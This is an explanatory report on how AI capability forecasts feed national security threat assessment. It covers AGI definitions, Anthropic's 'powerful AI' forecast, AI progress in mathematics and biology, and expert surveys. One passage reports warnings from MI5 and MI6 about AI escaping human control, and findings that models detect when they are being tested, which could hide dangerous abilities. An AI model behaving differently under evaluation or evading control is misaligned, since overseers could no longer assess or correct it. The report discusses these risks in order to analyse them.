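# AI capability forecasts as grounds for national security threat assessment

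## Capability forecasts and threat assessments: the basic terms

An AI capability forecast is an estimate of the probability that an AI system will be able to do a stated task at a stated level by a stated date. AI companies, academic researchers and professional forecasters publish them. A threat assessment is a judgement of who or what could seriously harm a state, by what means, how likely the harm is and how soon it could come. Intelligence agencies have long written them about foreign armies, spies and terrorists, and now write them about AI as well. Because much of the worry about AI concerns systems that nobody has built yet, the agencies have to rely on forecasts.

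In October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, gave an annual speech on threats to the country. Al-Monitor's *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026), a Reuters summary of the speech, lists AI alongside two hostile states. McCallum also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre. *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it is MI5's third such centre, after one for terrorism and one for state threats, and that McCallum said its job was to "separate the bluster from the realities".

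The reasoning that leads from a forecast to a government decision has five steps:

1. Define the target: say which ability is at issue and how anyone would recognise it.
2. Forecast it: give a date and a probability.
3. Trace a path to harm: work out who would use the ability, against what, and what else they would need.
4. Write the assessment: put the judgement, and the doubt about it, into words that ministers and officials can use.
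5. Decide: spend money, change the law, prepare a plan or wait.

A mistake at any step carries through to the later ones. For example, if the ability in a forecast is badly defined, an accurate date for it is of little use to someone judging a threat.

### The parts of a capability forecast

A complete forecast includes a system, a task, a standard of comparison, a date and a probability. The system may be any AI or only a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It also matters whether the system works alone or with a skilled person. The standard of comparison sets how well the system must do the task, and compared with whom. "Expert-level" means little until the forecaster specifies which experts, since a new doctoral graduate and the head of a laboratory both count as trained specialists. The probability allows the forecast to be scored for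 accuracy, which is impossible if the forecaster says only that something "could" happen by 2030, because that claim is consistent with any outcome.

Official forecasts often leave some of this open. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, a page from the London defence think tank RUSI, reports a forecast by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on cyber security. The NCSC judges that by 2028 attackers will likely use AI to exploit known weaknesses in legacy technology "at scale across critical national infrastructure". The table below splits that forecast into parts and sets an invented, testable version beside it.

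| Part | The NCSC forecast | A testable version (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| System | "AI-enabled cyber capabilities" | Any AI model on public sale, working without human help |
| Task | Exploiting known vulnerabilities in legacy technology | Taking control of a test copy of a water company's old control system, using only publicly documented flaws |
| Standard of comparison | "At scale" | Success on at least as many of ten test copies as a professional testing team manages in a week |
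| Date | By 2028 | On or before 31 December 2028 |
| Probability | "Likely" | 70% |

Some of the gaps are small. "By 2028" could mean before the year starts or before it ends, and agencies have official tables that tie words such as "likely" to ranges of probability. The phrase "at scale" is a bigger problem because two honest judges could look at the same year of attacks and disagree about whether the forecast came true.

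The rewritten forecast has drawbacks too, because a test copy differs from a working waterworks and the test leaves out the original sentence's prediction that attackers will actually do this. That prediction is about people's conduct and belongs in a threat assessment, but the official wording combines it with a prediction about what AI will be able to do. If no wave of attacks comes, nobody will be able to tell from the official forecast alone whether the AI fell short, the attackers had other plans or the defenders replaced their old equipment in time.

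Precise criteria can also change the forecast date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, notes that forecasting websites must choose criteria that someone can verify. Such criteria are narrower and easier to meet, so the dates on these sites are probably earlier than those experts give for a broader idea of the same thing.

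### Artificial general intelligence and its variants

The target that draws the most attention is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that does most economically valuable or cognitive work at least as well as people. There is no agreed definition. Sarma and colleagues describe eight in current use, which differ a good deal in what a system would have to do to qualify.

Several definitions compare AI with people at work. OpenAI's founding charter uses the phrase "most economically valuable work" but does not specify which work counts or how much of it is "most". High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the usual term in surveys of researchers, covers a similar idea. A stricter variant, top-human-expert-dominating AI, requires a system to match or beat the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Another approach, based on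 psychology, scores AI on ten areas of human cognition, such as reasoning and memory. On that scale GPT-4 reached 27% and GPT-5 57%, with severe weaknesses in long-term memory.

The remaining definitions each focus on one ability or effect. Some describe a system that sets and pursues complex goals without a person specifying the method. Others describe one that can automate nearly all AI research, and so speed up the development of its successors, or one that can carry scientific research from hypothesis to experiment at expert level. "Transformative AI" is defined only by its effect, a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

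The choice among these changes the forecast date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while for the full automation of labour it was 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year gap partly to deployment, since automating all labour takes economic change as well as ability. Deployment is very unlikely to explain the whole gap, because a machine that outperforms people at every task could seemingly do every job, and 69 years is a very long time for employers to leave it unused. Some of the gap probably comes from the wording, as the RAND review reports that different framings of a single definition can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years.

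Even careful writers switch between definitions. The RAND text, which language models drafted and researchers checked, describes HLMI in one place as outperforming humans at every task and in another as doing most human professions as well as a typical person, which is a much lower standard. A reader who sees "2047" in a government briefing needs to know which definition the date refers to. In war games held in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied widely with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

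### Capability, deployment and social change

A second source of confusion is the stage that a forecast refers to. Sarma and colleagues separate three:

- **A capability exists.** Some system can do the task for the first time, probably inside the company that built it.
- **People deploy it.** The capability becomes part of widely used products or of everyday work.
- **It changes society.** Effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states become large enough to measure.

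Computer scientists usually forecast the first stage, while economists usually forecast the last stage. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

The gaps between stages can be long. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software can spread much faster. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues still use the three stages to sort forecasts but warn against assuming that the old delays will hold, partly because a capable enough AI system might help speed up its own adoption.

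Security analysts care most about the first stage, because an attack may need only a competent group with a working system, while the economy changes only after a great many firms and workers change what they do. The relevant delay for analysts is the access lag, the time between a capability first existing in a leading laboratory and a given actor having it. A hostile state that steals a model can cut that lag to almost nothing, before most of the economy has adopted the capability. Analysts also do not need to wait for AGI, because a system well short of it could still be dangerous in cyber operations or biology. For this reason, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set capability thresholds, which are levels of specific dangerous abilities at which they promise stronger precautions.

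The first stage is also the hardest for outsiders to observe, because it happens on a company's own computers and a good score on a narrow test may not show whether the broader ability exists. Some frameworks therefore use the computing power that goes into training a model as an indicator, since it is easier to observe. Sarma and colleagues regard this as a crude supplement, because the same amount of computing can produce quite different abilities and developers may design around any fixed limit. They add that security planners should weigh a new capability by whether it changes the existing balance, for example between attackers and defenders in cyberspace.

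### What a threat assessment contains

Analysts usually break a threat into capability, intent, opportunity and consequence. Capability is what an adversary can do, intent is what it wants to do, opportunity is whether it can reach the target and obtain what it needs, and consequence is how much damage would follow. The labels vary, but the same questions come up. In *Driving in the Dark*, a study of prediction in American defence, Danzig (2011) imagines telling a national security adviser that another country will probably develop a nuclear weapon. The adviser will immediately want to know when, how many, how reliable they will be, whether the country can mount them on missiles and what it intends to do with them.

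McCallum's account of Russia, as reported by Al-Monitor, covers both intent and capability. McCallum judges that Russia is escalating its hostile activity, which is a claim about intent. The account also says that the expulsion of 1,000 officials from embassies since the invasion of Ukraine has reduced Russia's capabilities, so it now relies on criminals and local volunteers. Russia denies involvement. An analyst who considered only intent would overstate the danger by ignoring this loss of capability, but measuring capability by embassy staff alone would leave out the criminals and volunteers.

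Such judgements draw on several kinds of evidence. The NCSC says it combines classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and open sources to reach the key judgements in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. Published AI forecasts can be part of any of the last three.

These terms are harder to apply to AI, and how much harder depends on who or what poses the threat. They fit a rival state that uses AI fairly well, because analysts already study such a state's intentions and AI mainly adds to its means. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites security analyses by AI companies which indicate that state-associated groups use AI tools in cyber operations. But a state's capability may now depend on a commercial model, so analysts have to forecast a company's products as well as a government's plans.

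The balance between the terms is different for small groups. Terrorists have often had the intent to cause mass casualties but lacked the means, which gave analysts some comfort. The question now is uplift, or how much more an actor can do with AI than with the tools it already had. McCallum said that MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and attack methods. The misuse that worries him most, biological weapons, has not happened. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. But information is only one requirement. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, whom Constantin quotes, says that know-how, materials, equipment and delivery remain large barriers. She considers well-resourced groups and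 states the more immediate concern because AI "amplifies expertise that is already there". On that view, a forecast of what a model can do covers part of the capability term and very little of the opportunity term.

The vocabulary fits worst when the threat is an AI system acting against its operators' wishes, because there may be no adversary behind the harm. In an October 2025 speech quoted by the House of Lords Library, McCallum said that AI "may never 'mean' us harm" but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm. A year later he spoke of having no historical experience of "an actor which is smarter than we are". Gulf News' *Could AI escape human control?* reported in December 2026 that the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had since warned of a threat to human control too.

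When the possible threat is an AI system itself, the usual evidence of intent, such as intercepted messages and past statements, is of limited help. The nearest substitute is a record of how the system behaves in tests. But Bengio and colleagues found that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Opportunity, in this case, depends largely on what the operators have connected the system to and what they allow it to do. Bengio and colleagues avoid the problem of intent by sorting risks by cause: malfunctions, which include loss of control; malicious use; and systemic risks, such as disruption to labour markets.

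### Prediction in defence before the AI forecasts

Doubts about planning on forecasts are older than the current AI boom. Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy and chairman of the CNAS board (CNAS 2011), argued that long-term predictions about national security will probably prove wrong and that the defence community should "prepare to be unprepared". American planners in 1990 did not foresee the break-up of the Soviet Union, the attacks of September 11, 2001 or the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, and armoured vehicles designed to fight the Soviet army proved vulnerable to roadside bombs. Danzig did not think better methods would solve the problem, because technology, economies, politics and warfare all change at once. He wanted planners to keep predicting but also to prepare for their predictions to fail, by making decisions faster while postponing those that could wait, building factories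 that can switch products, choosing adaptable equipment, replacing it sooner, and keeping several competing designs alive. His argument is strongest for forecasts years or decades ahead, and he accepted that routine short-term predictions are generally right. Forecasts of AI two or three years ahead fall between the two, although Danzig noted that experts already regarded the evolution of software over five to ten years as generally unpredictable. He also held that it is harder to predict when something will happen than what will happen. Europeans had discussed the possibility of a great war for decades before 1914, yet bond prices did not fall significantly in the weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand.

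## The forecast of expert-level AI across the sciences, and where each field stands

The best-known forecast of expert-level AI across the sciences comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In March 2025, when the White House was collecting advice for a national AI plan, Anthropic (2025) wrote that "powerful AI", its preferred term for something close to AGI, "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". To count as powerful AI, a system needs four properties:

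- intellectual ability at least equal to a Nobel laureate's in "most disciplines", with mathematics, engineering, biology and computer science as the named examples;
- the use of every interface open to a person doing digital work, from text, audio and video to a mouse, a keyboard and the internet;
- the ability to reason through complex tasks on its own for hours, days or even weeks, asking for clarification when it needs to;
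- control of laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

Anthropic published three versions of this forecast, which differ in strength. On its website, Anthropic wrote that it expects such systems "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". In the introduction to the submission, it wrote that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which lasts until January 2029. The website version will be wrong if early 2027 passes without such a system, whereas the "could" version is too loose to score. Anthropic gave no probability for any of the three.

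### The security measures Anthropic asked for

Anthropic used the forecast to support a long list of requests to the government. It asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, which tested new models by agreement with the companies. It also wanted the national standards body to write security tests for powerful AI, and the testers to have classified computing facilities.

Anthropic also wanted tighter export controls, including limits on the H20, a chip made for sale to China, and anti-smuggling agreements with high-risk countries that host more than 50,000 American chips. At the time, buyers in a middle tier of countries could order up to 1,700 of the more powerful H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a licence. Anthropic suggested lowering that limit. To prevent theft from the laboratories, it proposed direct channels to the intelligence agencies and faster security clearances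 for industry staff. It also asked the agencies to make rival countries' AI development a top priority for intelligence collection.

Some of the supporting evidence concerned models that already existed. Anthropic reported that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed "concerning improvements" in supporting parts of biological weapons development, and that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 answered most questions about making such weapons, even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious.

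The requests therefore depend on the forecast to different degrees. Government testing would be worthwhile whether powerful AI arrived in 2027 or 2035, but Anthropic's request for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027 makes much less sense if the forecast date is wrong.

### Amodei's essays and other laboratory leaders

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had set out the idea in October 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about the good that AI could do. He defined powerful AI as "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields" and thought it could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. In January 2026, his *The Adolescence of Technology* repeated the definition, this time as the level of AI that raises "civilizational concerns". Amodei now wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, "although it could also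 be considerably further out". His earliest date had moved from 2026 to about 2027.

In the 2026 essay, Amodei also treats the forecast as a security problem. He asks the reader to imagine a country of 50 million people appearing in about 2027, all much more capable than any Nobel laureate, and argues that a competent official would probably call it the most serious national security threat in a century. That is a higher standard than the one Anthropic gave the White House, which a system could meet by matching laureates in most disciplines. Fortune (2026) highlights the underlying prediction that by about 2027 computing clusters will be large enough to run millions of copies of a model, each at superhuman speed. The danger also comes from the number and speed of these copies, which tests of how well one model solves scientific problems barely measure. In a later post, Amodei wrote that the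 risks "are clearly here" and called for binding regulation.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos, also in January 2026, Amodei stood by his forecast that a model would reach the level of a Nobel laureate across many fields in 2026 or 2027. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, shared the stage and was more cautious. He gave even odds that a system with all human cognitive abilities would exist by the end of the decade. His reason was that coding and mathematics are easier to automate because their answers are easy to check, while checking a prediction in chemistry or physics may require an experiment, which takes longer.

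OpenAI had set narrower targets of an automated AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. According to Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, when the company launched GPT-6 Astra in 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, declared that AGI had arrived, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the model the research intern he had wanted. Pachocki's claim is more modest and easier for an outsider to test than Brockman's, which is hard to check without a definition of AGI.

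### Mathematics

AI has advanced furthest in mathematics. The strongest evidence comes from open problems, which improve on benchmarks because their answers could not have been in a model's training data and because the model is compared with every mathematician who has tried them.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture held that if a map built from polynomials passes a simple test at every point, another polynomial map can undo it. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves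 a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several independent mathematicians have since confirmed the result. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, pointed out that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

In September OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a million-dollar prize. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that the company wrote out its results in full in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. On November 20, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, explains that it got little attention because Alpöge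 released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same day.

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are spread. There is a standard estimate of how many primes lie below a number x, and the hypothesis implies that the true count never strays from it by much more than the square root of x. Alpöge and Claude produced the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in the language. No one could read that in a day, but volunteers could check it in a day. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they describe four checks:

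1. Experts in number theory and in Lean had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics that existed before the proof.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code is exactly Mathlib's statement, which rules out a correct proof of something subtly different.
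4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof. Two of them come with their own formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

The result is correct, but it does not show what Claude can do alone. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a letter in which Alpöge says he chose the approach, which combined two ideas from a much simpler setting, and guided Claude to the right version of the real problem. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof therefore came from a leading model working with a first-rate number theorist employed by the model's developer.

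Another Anthropic project came closer to full autonomy. Anthropic reports that a team of Claude agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, and that people occasionally commented on priorities but supplied no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. Mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s, however, so the agents did not have to discover whether the theorem was true.

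No one has explained the Riemann proof yet. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called the result an "unreadable travesty of slop". Human experts have explained an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement about the same function, and *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) contrasts it on that point with other recent AI proofs. Mathematicians value a proof largely for the ideas that others can take from it, so they value an unexplained one less. But Anthropic's definition does not require explanations, and a person who only wants to know whether a statement is true does not need one.

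AI progressed faster than well-informed people expected. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that neither people nor AI had made progress on the Riemann hypothesis. That may well have been accurate at the time, but the proof came three months later. A week before it appeared, the forecast on the site Metaculus was still for a proof in about 2035. Forecasters also underestimated how well AI would do on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on its hardest versions.

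### Theoretical computer science

Theoretical computer science resembles mathematics in that its results are proofs, and AI is now doing original work there too. A recent example concerns the minimum spanning tree, which is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as the least cable needed to join a group of towns. On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that finds one in linear time, meaning the work grows in proportion to the size of the network. Computer scientists had known since the 1990s how to do this using random choices, but whether it could be done without them had been an open question for decades.

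The three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They had used GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released less than a week before. They verified, simplified and clarified its work, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) relates in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. In the Riemann case, by contrast, a person supplied the opening idea and machines did the checking. In another post that week, Aaronson wrote that such use of AI had become standard.

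### Biology and chemistry

Biology and chemistry have no equivalent of Lean. A claim about a protein or a reaction has to be tested by experiment, which takes time and materials, so most tests of AI in these fields measure something easier to check, such as how well a model answers questions.

AI models passed trained specialists on short scientific questions some time ago. By late 2025, the best models tested by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) beat its baseline for PhD-level experts by up to 60% on open-ended questions in biology and chemistry. They were also up to 90% better than experts at advising on laboratory experiments that had gone wrong. But AISI warns that short questions do not test the reasoning and planning a model needs to guide a person through a complex experiment. The comparison is also with PhD-level experts, who are well below the level of a Nobel laureate.

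Progress in biology since then looks less dramatic than in mathematics. SecureBio is an organisation that tests AI models for biological risk. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the model as highly capable, but with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step change in biological ability. The same model produced the spanning tree algorithm within a week of going on sale. The contrast suggests a real difference between the fields, though it may be partly because earlier models had already scored so well on the biology benchmarks that there was little room for a jump.

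OpenAI has begun to test abilities closer to research, in two tests it calls exploratory. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis and estimates the probability that the experiment will support the hypothesis. The answers come from 21 results that seven academics obtained in 2025 or 2026 and have not shared publicly, so the model cannot have memorised them. The design is good, but 21 results is a very small sample. In the second test, the model develops new methods for computational biology, and OpenAI grades their accuracy and novelty separately. The tasks include predicting how stable a protein is and how a virus interacts with the bacteria it infects. A computer can score those predictions against known results, so the test covers the part of biology that is most like mathematics.

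### Laboratory and physical work

The fourth property in Anthropic's definition, control of laboratory equipment and robots, has the thinnest evidence. The firm Sequitur Research measured how much of a laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out on its own. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a two-stage assessment of its first findings. Turner notes that all of this took place in simulation. A simulation can show whether the model picks sensible steps in a sensible order, but it is a weaker test of whether the model would notice a contaminated sample or a badly calibrated instrument.

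Many existing benchmarks use charts and images that scientists selected for publication, which are cleaner than raw laboratory data. In November 2026 OpenAI released BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* says the benchmark is needed because daily laboratory work is full of failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI acknowledges that models still fall short on this sort of work. Laboratories expect these skills of junior scientists, so the result counts against any claim that models have reached the level of a Nobel laureate in biology.

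### Research judgement

Scientists also have to choose questions worth pursuing and spot doomed plans early. These skills are a large part of what separates a great researcher from a competent one, and they are hard to test because experts disagree. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that existing benchmarks rarely test whether a model can judge a research idea before anyone spends time and computing power on it, and warn that automated researchers without this ability could scale up flawed methods.

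*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgement in one field, AI safety. Experienced researchers scored research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 from one to five, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, the estimated agreement between researchers was 53%, barely above chance. It rose to 68% after discussion, when only judgements made with strong confidence were counted. The team then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and estimates that a researcher would agree with the benchmark's answer on these pairs 77% of the time.

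The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. With only 92 pairs, the standard error for random guessing is about five percentage points (the square root of 0.25/92), so 60% is a little less than two standard errors above chance. Nearly all the other models were also within two standard errors of chance. Fable 5 agreed more often, 69% of the time, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each proposal fits the question.

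Newer models have not closed the gap. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 and found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance and two other new models scored near chance (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*). The error margins are too wide to establish that GPT-6.2 Astra is worse than Fable 5, but there is no sign that the progress in mathematics has carried over.

Models did much better on a different test. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, October 2026) gave them a fixed problem in AI research and let them design a series of experiments. A separate AI agent wrote the code so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. The test measured judgement, or "taste", by the computing it saves, so a researcher who reaches an expert's score with half the experimental computing has twice the taste. Twenty-four human experts took part, at least two for each of eight tasks, and the best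 attempt among them at each task set the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost.

The two results are compatible. In Sherburn's test, the model gets the result of each experiment, can correct itself, and has a score to improve. In TASTE, it must judge a plan from the text alone, and the only standard is the opinion of other researchers. Sherburn's definition of research taste includes picking interesting problems, but TasteVal deliberately leaves that out. So there is good evidence that AI can run a line of experiments efficiently once someone has chosen the problem, but little evidence so far that it can choose the problem well.

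### Uneven ability and the shift to testing

Across the fields, models are strongest where a machine can quickly check whether an answer is right, which is close to the pattern Hassabis described at Davos. This is partly because developers can train a model by letting it attempt millions of problems and rewarding the correct answers, provided that something can identify them. No answer key exists for a question such as which safety project deserves funding, so Baig and colleagues had to build one from human opinion.

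The unevenness also appears in ordinary office work. The research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard the group expects of an employee, including the two models that lead its index of general capability. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. That is one critic's experience, but it fits Hong's result.

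A security analyst can therefore infer little about a model's ability at one task from its success or failure at another. A model that proves famous theorems may be of limited help in a laboratory, and one that fails at office work may still be very good at finding flaws in software, where an attack either works or does not.

AI's uneven abilities also change which stages of research are slow. In *AI in Science*, a September 2026 study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, and nearly half used it every day. Yet about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such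 as testing and checking.

If ideas become easy to produce but experiments stay slow, even a system that reasons like a Nobel laureate would speed up biology much less than AI has sped up mathematics. A country's laboratories, equipment and trained technicians would then matter more in judging what it could do with AI.

### Which parts of the forecast have come true

Measured against Anthropic's four properties, the record in early December 2026 is mixed.

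| Property | Best evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Matches Nobel laureates in most disciplines | Solved famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science; beat PhD-level experts on questions in biology and chemistry | Met for solving set problems in two fields; not shown for most disciplines |
| Uses every digital interface | Models work with code, files and the internet, but none of six met Epoch AI's employee standard on its real tasks | Largely met as an ability, not as reliable work |
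| Works alone for days or weeks | Claude agents worked for eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem, largely by themselves | Met, at least for work that a machine can check |
| Controls laboratories, robots and factories | Simulated laboratory workflows | Not shown |

The third property has probably changed fastest. In January 2026 Amodei cited an estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person about four hours, and the Fermat run took place seven months later. That run was a favourable case, though, because it used a team of agents with a proof checker to catch mistakes. The result may not extend to work in which errors go unnoticed.

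Part of Anthropic's forecast cannot be tested as worded. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, computer science or engineering, three of the four disciplines Anthropic names. Biology and chemistry have laureates, but none of these studies used them as the comparison group. Doing so would be difficult, because scientists win the prize for a particular discovery, often decades afterwards, and there is no score for a model to match. "Most disciplines" is also unclear, because Anthropic did not list the disciplines or say how to count them. Counting mathematics, theoretical computer science and programming as separate fields would give a better result for AI than counting botany, geology and experimental physics.

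Outsiders also see the evidence late. Scientific American reported that the Claude model behind the August advance on prime numbers was an unreleased research version, so the best existing system may be more capable than any that independent testers have tried. If Anthropic or a rival announced in January 2027 that an internal model met the definition, nobody outside the company could quickly confirm or refute the claim.

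The deadline for Anthropic's forecast has not yet passed. It is early 2027 under the firm wording on the company's website, and two years later under the wording in the introduction to its submission.

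## Forecasts made by asking people

Anthropic can test models that nobody outside the company has seen, but it has a commercial interest in what people expect of them. Governments can get a broader view from forecasts that combine many people's answers. These forecasts come from large surveys of AI researchers, panels whose members answer new questions every month, and websites where anyone can post a prediction.

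### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys of this kind go back to at least 1972, when Donald Michie polled people attending a lecture series at University College London. Most of them thought that something like human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). They were right, but their forecast set no upper limit on how long it would take.

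The best-known modern series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. The research group AI Impacts has run it four times since 2016, most recently in December 2024. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe the third round, which took place in autumn 2023 and had 2,778 respondents. It worked as follows:

1. The team wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and offered to pay them. About 15% took part.
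2. Each person received a random selection of the questions. The one about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) went to enough of them to produce 1,714 usable answers. Grace and colleagues define HLMI as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
3. Half the respondents named the years by which they thought HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave its probability within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years.
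4. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, which gave that person's probability for every year.
5. It then averaged the curves, year by year. The headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. Respondents in 2023 gave HLMI an average 10% chance of arriving by 2027. This contradicts Anthropic's forecast less than it may seem to, because HLMI covers every task, including physical ones, while "powerful AI" has to match Nobel laureates only in most disciplines.

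The 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023 is hard to interpret. Both surveys included the same 32 questions about single tasks, such as folding laundry. The expected dates for these tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and eleven moved later. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys, and researchers seem to have changed their general outlook much more than their expectations of particular tasks. The larger sample probably does not explain the shift, because Grace and colleagues found that adding four venues had no notable effect on opinion.

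### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

When each survey has different respondents, it is difficult to tell whether people have changed their minds. In 2019, one team resurveyed some of the people who had answered the 2016 survey. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that this group's forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had moved from 2062 to 2076, although the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

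A standing panel avoids the problem by questioning the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes one such panel, LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) started in June 2025. FRI studies forecasting methods and has also surveyed specialists on biological risk. LEAP's 339 experts include heavily cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at frontier AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions for comparison. Most of the superforecasters earned that title by finishing in the top 2% of a tournament funded by an American intelligence research agency. Participants write out their reasons, and the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys.

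In August and September 2025, 277 of the experts took part in the round on AI in science, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). One question was about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems of which people had solved only one. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve another by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter below 30%. They differed just as much on medicine. The most optimistic quarter expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter expected less than 10%.

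Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the total variation in the forecasts to disagreement between experts and 49% to each expert's own uncertainty. So even if the panel talked until everyone agreed, about half of the uncertainty would probably remain.

In April and May 2026 the panel made forecasts about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

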